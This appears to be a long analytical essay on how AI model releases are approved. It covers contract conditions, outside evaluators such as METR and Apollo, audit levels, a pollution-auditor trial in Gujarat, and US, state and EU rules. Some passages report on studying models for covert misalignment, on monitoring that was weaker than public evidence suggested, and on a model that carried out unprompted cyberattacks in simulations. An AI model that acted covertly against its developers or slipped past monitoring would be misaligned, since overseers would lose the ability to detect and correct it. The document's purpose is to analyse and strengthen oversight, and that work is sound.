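Pfizer had a large financial interest in getting its vaccine authorised, but it couldn't authorise the vaccine itself. An AI developer that is paid only on delivery has the same kind of interest in releasing its model, and it also decides whether to release it. The condition that worked well for Pfizer's vaccine may therefore give much weaker protection in an AI contract.

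A non-refundable deposit would reduce the developer's incentive to approve the model, because the developer would keep some of the money even if the model were never released. But few customers will want to pay for a model they may never receive. Governments accepted that risk with vaccines because the pandemic was costing them far more than the vaccines did, and a business that wants a somewhat better chatbot has no comparable reason.

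### Who certifies that the safety condition has been met

A safety condition in a contract can tempt a developer to refuse a release for commercial reasons. Suppose a developer has promised a model to a bank for $200 million, and another bank then offers $400 million for exclusive access. The developer could announce that the model had failed its safety review, cancel the first contract, and approve the model a month later for the second bank. A developer that had rented too many computers would be just as tempted if a failed review let it stop paying for them.

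A supplier that had been cheated once by a false safety refusal would doubt the next safety delay even if it was genuine, and would probably charge more for the clause or decline to include it.

The customer can't certify the condition, because it usually wants the model. A court could step in afterwards. US courts generally expect parties to act in good faith, and they are reluctant to let a party benefit from deliberately causing a condition to fail. But the customer would have to prove what happened, and the developer holds the test results.

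A better arrangement is for the developer's reviewers to decide whether the model is safe enough, and for an outside auditor or arbitrator to check only that the decision is genuine. The outsider confirms that the named reviewers made the decision, that they used criteria written before the tests, and that the company is also withholding the model from comparable customers. This check should take only days, because the outsider doesn't have to judge how dangerous the model is.

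The outside arbitrator also shouldn't be able to order a release. A commercial arbitrator with no knowledge of biological weapons could otherwise force the developer to release a model that its safety team had rejected for good reason. If the arbitrator finds that the stated reason for a refusal was false, the developer should pay compensation.

The parties can also make a false refusal less profitable, so that they rely less on the certificate. The delivery clause above stops the developer from selling the model to a better-paying rival first. The developer also still owes the full fee for its computers under the reassignment clause, so it can't use a failed review to avoid paying.

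## Bringing in reviewers from outside

An arbitrator can check that a developer's refusal to release a model is genuine. More often, outside organisations called third-party evaluators check whether an approval is justified, either by testing the model themselves or by reviewing the developer's safety evidence. They work in four main ways, some of which let them find out far more than others.

Suppose a developer's staff attack a model's safeguards five times and report only the fifth attempt, the one time the safeguards held. An outsider who tests the model before release might break the safeguards again, given enough time. An outsider who reviews the developer's risk report would read only about the fifth attempt. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its safety framework would confirm that it had run the required test and passed. An embedded evaluator, with an employee's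 access, could look up all five attempts.

| Form | Who chooses and who pays | What the reviewer sees | How long | What they may publish | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer chooses; donors or governments often pay | The model, sometimes an earlier version | Usually until the launch at most | Depends on the contract | No |
| Review of the risk report | Developer usually chooses; donors pay for METR's work | The report, sometimes with passages the public can't see | Can finish months after release | Developer may hold a veto | No |
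| Audit against the framework | Developer usually chooses and pays | Rules, records and staff | Often once a year, looking back | Often only a summary | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer chooses; donors pay for METR's work | Internal systems, with exceptions | Months, or with no end date | Findings, minus redactions | No |

The developer usually chooses the reviewer, which worries experts quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if unpaid. Contracts can restrict reviewers too. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

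METR, at least, takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

An audit against the framework is probably the easiest of the four to do well, because the auditor can compare written records with written rules, even if the rules are weak. Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

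### METR's October review

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote a risk report on the models it had on 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable than Mythos 5. In one section, Anthropic considered whether these models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company never intended, and concluded that the risk was low. On 20 October, METR published its assessment of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

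Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the conclusion on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Several are about the models' aims, including the claim that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted computing environments, which Anthropic expects would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. Anthropic also claims that it has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model is low.

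METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

That reason matters for the next sign-off. If good safeguards keep a model safe, the developer may be able to reuse them on its successor. But if a model is safe because it isn't very capable, the argument gets weaker with every improvement, and the next release is meant to be more capable. A manager who told the board only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would leave out the reason, which is the most useful part of the review.

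Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. That version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring, and couldn't have discovered this without METR.

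Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, though the public doesn't see the reviews that a developer vetoes.

The review also came out about fourteen weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. METR's findings could influence later decisions, but they came too late to inform decisions made in July about the July models.

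### What deeper access added

METR had twice reviewed another part of Anthropic's evidence, on whether its models were speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous, with different access each time. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to publish them.

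By November METR had far more to work with, including extensive data that Anthropic hadn't published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in a companion study that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

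In May, METR could show that Anthropic's argument had gaps. In November, it could also measure the speed-up and reach its own view on the threshold. The person signing off needs findings like November's, because a developer can respond to gaps in its argument by writing a better argument about the same model.

Deeper access also meant that METR saw more confidential information. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow AI research down. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. The public therefore has to trust METR on some of the reasons for its conclusions.

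Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can compare a company's accounts with agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgement.

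### The embedded evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators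 at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other staff can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic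 on something else.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started there with a review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

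Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that independent evaluators shouldn't own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. If Faculty found those safeguards inadequate, it would be criticising its parent company's investment.

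OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four groups can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

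Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could matter a great deal to anyone looking for commercial pressure. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a test short because a customer was waiting. If no document proves it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

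Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged information creates a similar gap. An evaluator might see the delivery date in a customer contract, but not the lawyers' advice on what missing it would cost. The published terms don't make supply or customer contracts part of any evaluator's job. A developer that wanted evaluators to examine commercial pressure could easily add these contracts.

The harshest criticism of the METR plan came before anyone knew the terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR itself discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, of a kind that might require an accountant to decline the job.

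METR's reviews since then count against the first complaint. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called the company's report "far from adequate" or suggested that the company had missed its own threshold. But friendship could still affect what a reviewer thinks to investigate, and readers couldn't tell this from the finished review. The complaint about power stands, because Anthropic invited the evaluators in and no published term prevents it from asking them to leave.

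### How much an audit lets outsiders rely on

Reviews this different are hard to compare, so a group of researchers has proposed a scale. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding paper, "Frontier AI Auditing", has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

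At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time. Levels 2 and 3 require deeper access and rely less on trusting the company. At level 4, auditors check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it is trying to deceive them. Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

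If a level 1 auditor asked for the records of the five safeguard tests, the developer might hand over only the fifth. To reach level 4, auditors would need something like logs collected directly from the developer's computers, so that staff couldn't remove the four failures. They would also need to be sure that no tests ran on computers they didn't know about. Nobody has shown how to do all this at a company as large as Anthropic.

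METR's October review, which relied on one document from the company, seems closest to the bottom of the scale. The team now inside Anthropic should be able to reach a higher level. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people could lose control of a model.

A high level indicates how far readers can rely on an auditor's findings. It doesn't mean that the model is safe or that the auditor can stop a release.

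### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to hire and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team returned to some of the plants, unannounced, to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned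 more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their client. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

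The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

AI developers could copy the payment system almost exactly. They could pay into a pool, and somebody else could choose the evaluators and set their fees. Repeat checks would also work for some tests. If an evaluator reports that a classifier blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a second team can send the same requests to the same version and count again.

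Accuracy bonuses are much harder to copy for AI evaluations. Any competent person can use an instrument to measure pollution in a standard unit and compare the result with a legal limit. If METR judges that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers and a second evaluator disagrees, nobody can take a similar measurement to find out which of them deserves the bonus.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and plenty of firms able to measure smoke. There are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators. With four of each and a new draw every year, an evaluator would usually spend a year learning one company's systems and then start again at another. Three-year assignments would lose less knowledge but give evaluators more time to befriend the people they check.

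Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to act on honest reports. An AI developer that faced no threat of punishment might just publish a reply.

### A supervisor who could stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to combine pooled payment with the power that embedded evaluators lack. They propose putting an independent team inside each frontier developer. All the developers would contribute to a fund that pays the teams, and an independent body, which doesn't exist yet, would run the fund.

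Each team would raise a concern with a named senior manager, then with the board, and then with the independent body, with a time limit at every step. If that failed, the team's leader could order a stop. The leader wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the developer couldn't dismiss them. The power would cover a short published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
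- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

A supervisor who discovered a problem two days before a launch wouldn't have time to go through the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, along with a fast appeal. They would also require the supervisor to record decisions not to act, since a power can be useless if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had wide powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

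A contract could create all this without a new law. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house inspected members and could suspend or expel them. But a developer facing a stop that would cost it billions of dollars might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. A developer that signed alone would also fall behind its rivals, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed.

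The pooled fund needs protection from withdrawals too. If four developers each paid a quarter and one withdrew after a decision it disliked, the supervisors would lose a quarter of their budget. Developers could commit their contributions years ahead on take-or-pay terms, as they already do with suppliers of computing power.

A developer that accepted a supervisor would also have to change its customer contracts. If the supervisor stopped a release, a court might hold the developer responsible for the delay because it had chosen to be supervised. The delivery clause should therefore make supply depend on both the supervisor's consent and the internal reviewers' approval.

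Some people doubt that the supervisors could be expert enough. Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or hope to. Making supervisors wait before they could take a job with a developer would help, but it would also shrink the pool of applicants. The immature science that Cotra describes is a more serious problem for a supervisor than for an evaluator. An evaluator can publish an uncertain finding and let readers weigh it, but a supervisor has to approve or reject the release despite the uncertainty.

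Secrecy is also a problem, because a supervisor needs to see a developer's most valuable information and might later work at a rival. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR for this reason, although it tries to share details when a safety question requires them. The problem looks manageable in practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Stopping a release would be harder to keep confidential than a report, though. Customers and shareholders would want to know why the launch had not gone ahead, and the supervisor might be unable to tell them.

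I find accountability the most difficult objection. In the earlier example, a six-week delay with idle computers costs the developer $3.0 billion. The supervisor would lose nothing by ordering that delay but could lose their reputation by allowing a release that went wrong, so a nervous supervisor might stop too many releases. One who hoped for a job in the industry might stop too few. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge supervisors by whether they weighed the evidence properly, whatever the outcome, and would have the independent body publish its own decisions and mistakes. They accept that somebody would then have to check that body, and that every further checker would need checking too.

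Before handing over a permanent veto, a developer could try giving an outside team the power to delay each model's release once, by 14 days, for a written reason. With idle computers, a delay would cost at most $1 billion in the same example. The developer and its critics would learn something if the team never used the power, or used it on every model.

### Signs that an outside review is only a formality

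Somebody judging a sign-off can look for these signs:

- The reviewers had only an earlier version of the model.
- Their results are due after the launch.
- The company chose the questions, and the reviewers can't add any.
- The reviewers saw summaries but not the raw test results.
- A manager sits in on interviews with staff. METR has asked developers to allow private ones.
- The company can block publication, and the reviewers can't reveal that it did.
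- The redactions remove the reasons for a conclusion, and the reviewers can't say how much this matters.
- The reviewers' employer hopes to sell the developer something else.
- Nobody has to answer the findings before deciding on the release.

Several of these apply to METR's October review, but its criticisms are still believable because Anthropic had ample opportunity to prevent them. If METR had praised Anthropic's safeguards on the same terms, the praise would have been much less believable.

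## What governments can require or stop before a release

The European Union and three US states now require developers to publish or file safety documents, and some developers must also bring in outside reviewers. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

| Rule | In force | Duty before a release | Outside check | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
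| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | File a report with the EU's AI Office | Required, with two exceptions | It can restrict or recall a model, but doesn't approve releases |
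| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | None | Government tests, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | None that binds | Promised | No |
| US export controls | Used on AI models in June 2026 | None | None | Yes, on disputed authority |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating that in the report. Every three months, developers above the revenue threshold must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

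The most useful legal requirement for a sign-off is that developers follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that broke its published rules risked only embarrassment, but California can now fine it. The company can still change the rules first if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's May 2025 revision, which loosened a security standard eight days before a launch, would probably have been lawful under this law.

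A developer can also keep its stricter promises out of the document the state enforces. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real".

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A model that earns an extra $500 million a week, as in the earlier example, would make that in about 20 minutes. Bad publicity might cost the company far more, but a finance chief would not accept a six-week delay just to avoid the fine.

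New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the California, New York and Illinois laws now share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement.

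California and New York don't require outside evaluators, so they set no standard for an evaluator's independence. Neither state deals directly with commercial pressure. California's whistleblower protection comes closest, because it could cover an employee who reports that managers are hiding a catastrophic risk to keep a launch on schedule.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted most of the same requirements and added an audit. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

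The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owned Anthropic shares, but it wouldn't stop an auditor from judging a developer leniently to keep its business, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

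A yearly audit also comes too late to stop most releases. If a developer skips a required test in February 2028, the auditor may not report it until the following winter, by which time the company could have replaced the model twice. The audit could still make managers more careful, since they know somebody will check.

The published summaries of the Illinois law mention no requirement for auditors to look for commercial pressure. But the audit covers whatever the developer's framework contains, so a developer could add, for example, a rule barring anyone with a sales target from taking part in a release decision. The auditor would then have to check who took part.

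### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate each model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The first of two exceptions covers a model that the developer can show is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the whole process. This exception could easily cover a minor update but would be harder to use for a new flagship model.

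The second exception applies if the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Twenty business days is four weeks, as long as all the testing in the 12-week plan described earlier. A developer that waits for the final version before it starts looking will therefore miss its release date or go without an evaluator.

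By the time it releases the model, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report must include any outside evaluators' findings or explain why there were none. A developer acting in good faith may file the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

The AI Office doesn't have to answer before the launch, but afterwards the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $68 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is about $2 billion, which is as much as four weeks of lost sales in the earlier example and large enough to affect the decision.

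The code also does more about conflicts of interest than the state laws do. Its definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Under the code, developers should also give their own risk staff enough independence, and suitable incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking. Tying a safety team's bonuses to launch revenue would be hard to reconcile with that. But the code doesn't mention computing contracts or promised delivery dates.

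### Testing by the US and UK institutes

The US and UK governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, but both depend on developers' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). CAISI has about 30 staff and spends roughly a tenth of what the UK institute does. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and that one think tank estimates it needs $84 million.

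In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a more formal review process. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days for the review, some in the industry wanted 14, and the final order set 30. Trump had been due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the rejection to a few last-minute calls.

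*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers offer the government access to a model for "up to 30 days", so two days would also qualify. The period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. The process covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) judges to have advanced hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

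Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release timelines. In the 12-week plan, the government could test the model alongside the developer in weeks 5 to 8 without delaying the launch, but it would be testing the model without its safeguards, which the developer wouldn't finish until week 11. Waiting for the finished safeguards and then testing for the full 30 days would delay the launch by about three weeks.

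A poor test result has no automatic consequence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, and that neither they nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders don't know what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

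The UK institute can't delay a release either. Its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations came out after OpenAI had released the model. Publishing the finding could still affect customers and the next release. METR has roughly the same influence.

### What the US government did anyway

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the directive against foreign users that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials on the risks, but this voluntary review did not protect the company from the directive.

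Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly passed his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon has so many roles in Anthropic's business that it is hard to say whether Amazon stood to gain or lose from a shutdown. Its warning may have been entirely responsible, but Rasser points out that the government acted without publishing any independent check of the claim, and that Commerce's letter to Anthropic included no details of the concern.

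It isn't clear that the directive was legal. Commerce relied on export law, but when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software doesn't leave the country. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue.

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The request, which concerned cybersecurity, came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked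 an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI complied, negotiated, and announced a wide release about two weeks later. The White House then said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. If so, nobody in government took responsibility for a judgement OpenAI had waited for. Altman called the process very productive. Axios concluded that, after what happened to Fable 5, AI companies need to keep the government happy.

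A developer that delays a release at a government's request, rather than under an order, has arguably chosen to wait, so force majeure might not excuse the delay. Lawyers can address this by including government requests, as well as orders, among the events that suspend delivery.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence" with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

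The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure somebody fixes any problems.

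The accord's commitments aren't legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing.

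The quoted passages don't mention delaying or refusing a release. A company could keep every promise in them, learn from its auditor the day before launch that a safeguard doesn't work, launch anyway and fix the safeguard the following month. The passages also call for an "independent" auditor and committee but don't define the word, so a developer could choose an auditor that sells it other services.

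A director who wants an outside auditor can remind the chief executive that the company publicly promised one in the accord. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a claim for misleading its customers. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposes that Congress give the government authority to block models that independent testing finds unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This would be in addition to the waiting period and risk assessments already described. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a power to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while warning against overly broad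 regulatory power.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the tests would constrain companies much. He thinks a company that wanted to could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much.

A government power to block releases would make it easier for people inside a developer to justify a delay commercially. If the government also blocked rivals' equally dangerous models, customers would have nowhere better to go, so a delay would cost each company less. Lenders and suppliers would also find it harder to blame the company for being cautious. But managers might start to leave the judgement to the government and treat anything it hadn't blocked as safe.

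Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that the proposal would favour large companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that only developers with "armies of lawyers" could comply, so the leading companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the state laws would spare most start-ups, but it wouldn't help a company that grew past the threshold and then faced tests its larger rivals had shaped.

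Anthropic could also benefit from a slower race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked for a slowdown. But a government with the power to block the most dangerous models would probably use it first on the company with the most capable model. Anthropic might keep its lead for longer, but it would also risk having more of its launches blocked.

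Le Pogam also objects that nobody would check the regulator. An official who disliked a company could call its model unsafe, and the company might lose months of sales before a court intervened. This fear is reasonable because the June directive followed a public feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Rasser argues instead that leaving the law unwritten doesn't prevent arbitrary decisions, because in June the government shut down two models without a dedicated law. He proposes an agency that would review each model for 30 days before release and could run a 72-hour emergency review after a credible warning. It would have to give written reasons within 30 days. Its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline, and courts could overturn them. The agency could also require a fix, closer monitoring or narrower access instead of a complete shutdown.

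This would limit arbitrary decisions better than anything the US has now. It would also need people who can judge a frontier model in 30 days. Some critics think even the power to block a release is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

### When the judge is also a customer

The US government buys AI models and wants to use them with few restrictions, which is how its dispute with Anthropic began. The officials who assess a model may therefore work for a government that needs capabilities the model has, or that is angry with the company selling it.

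Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director decide which models the process covers, and it also directs officials to help federal agencies use those models for cyber defence. A model that the NSA finds unusually good at breaking into computers is therefore both a danger and a tool the agency might want. The NSA could favour a narrow release that gives government users the model first, whether or not that is safest for everyone else.

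Government testers only partly meet the standard of independence NASA uses for its checkers. They can be technically independent because they use their own classified tests, and they don't depend on the developer for money. But the Commerce Secretary, whose department issued the June directive, can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. A tester isn't independent in any useful sense if its boss has already taken a public position on the company being tested.

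Governments have managed this conflict before by having different officials buy a product and decide whether to approve it. In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services helped to buy Covid-19 vaccines, while the FDA, which is part of the same department, decided whether to authorise them. The large order for AstraZeneca's vaccine did not lead to authorisation.

The FDA had decades of practice, a statute and published standards, while the AI testers have a confidential framework. Rasser's proposals for fixed terms, protected funding and published findings would bring them closer to the FDA's position. Until reforms like these are in place, a developer's board should treat a favourable government test as useful evidence about hacking, and ask which agency ran it and what that agency hopes to do with the model.

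### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

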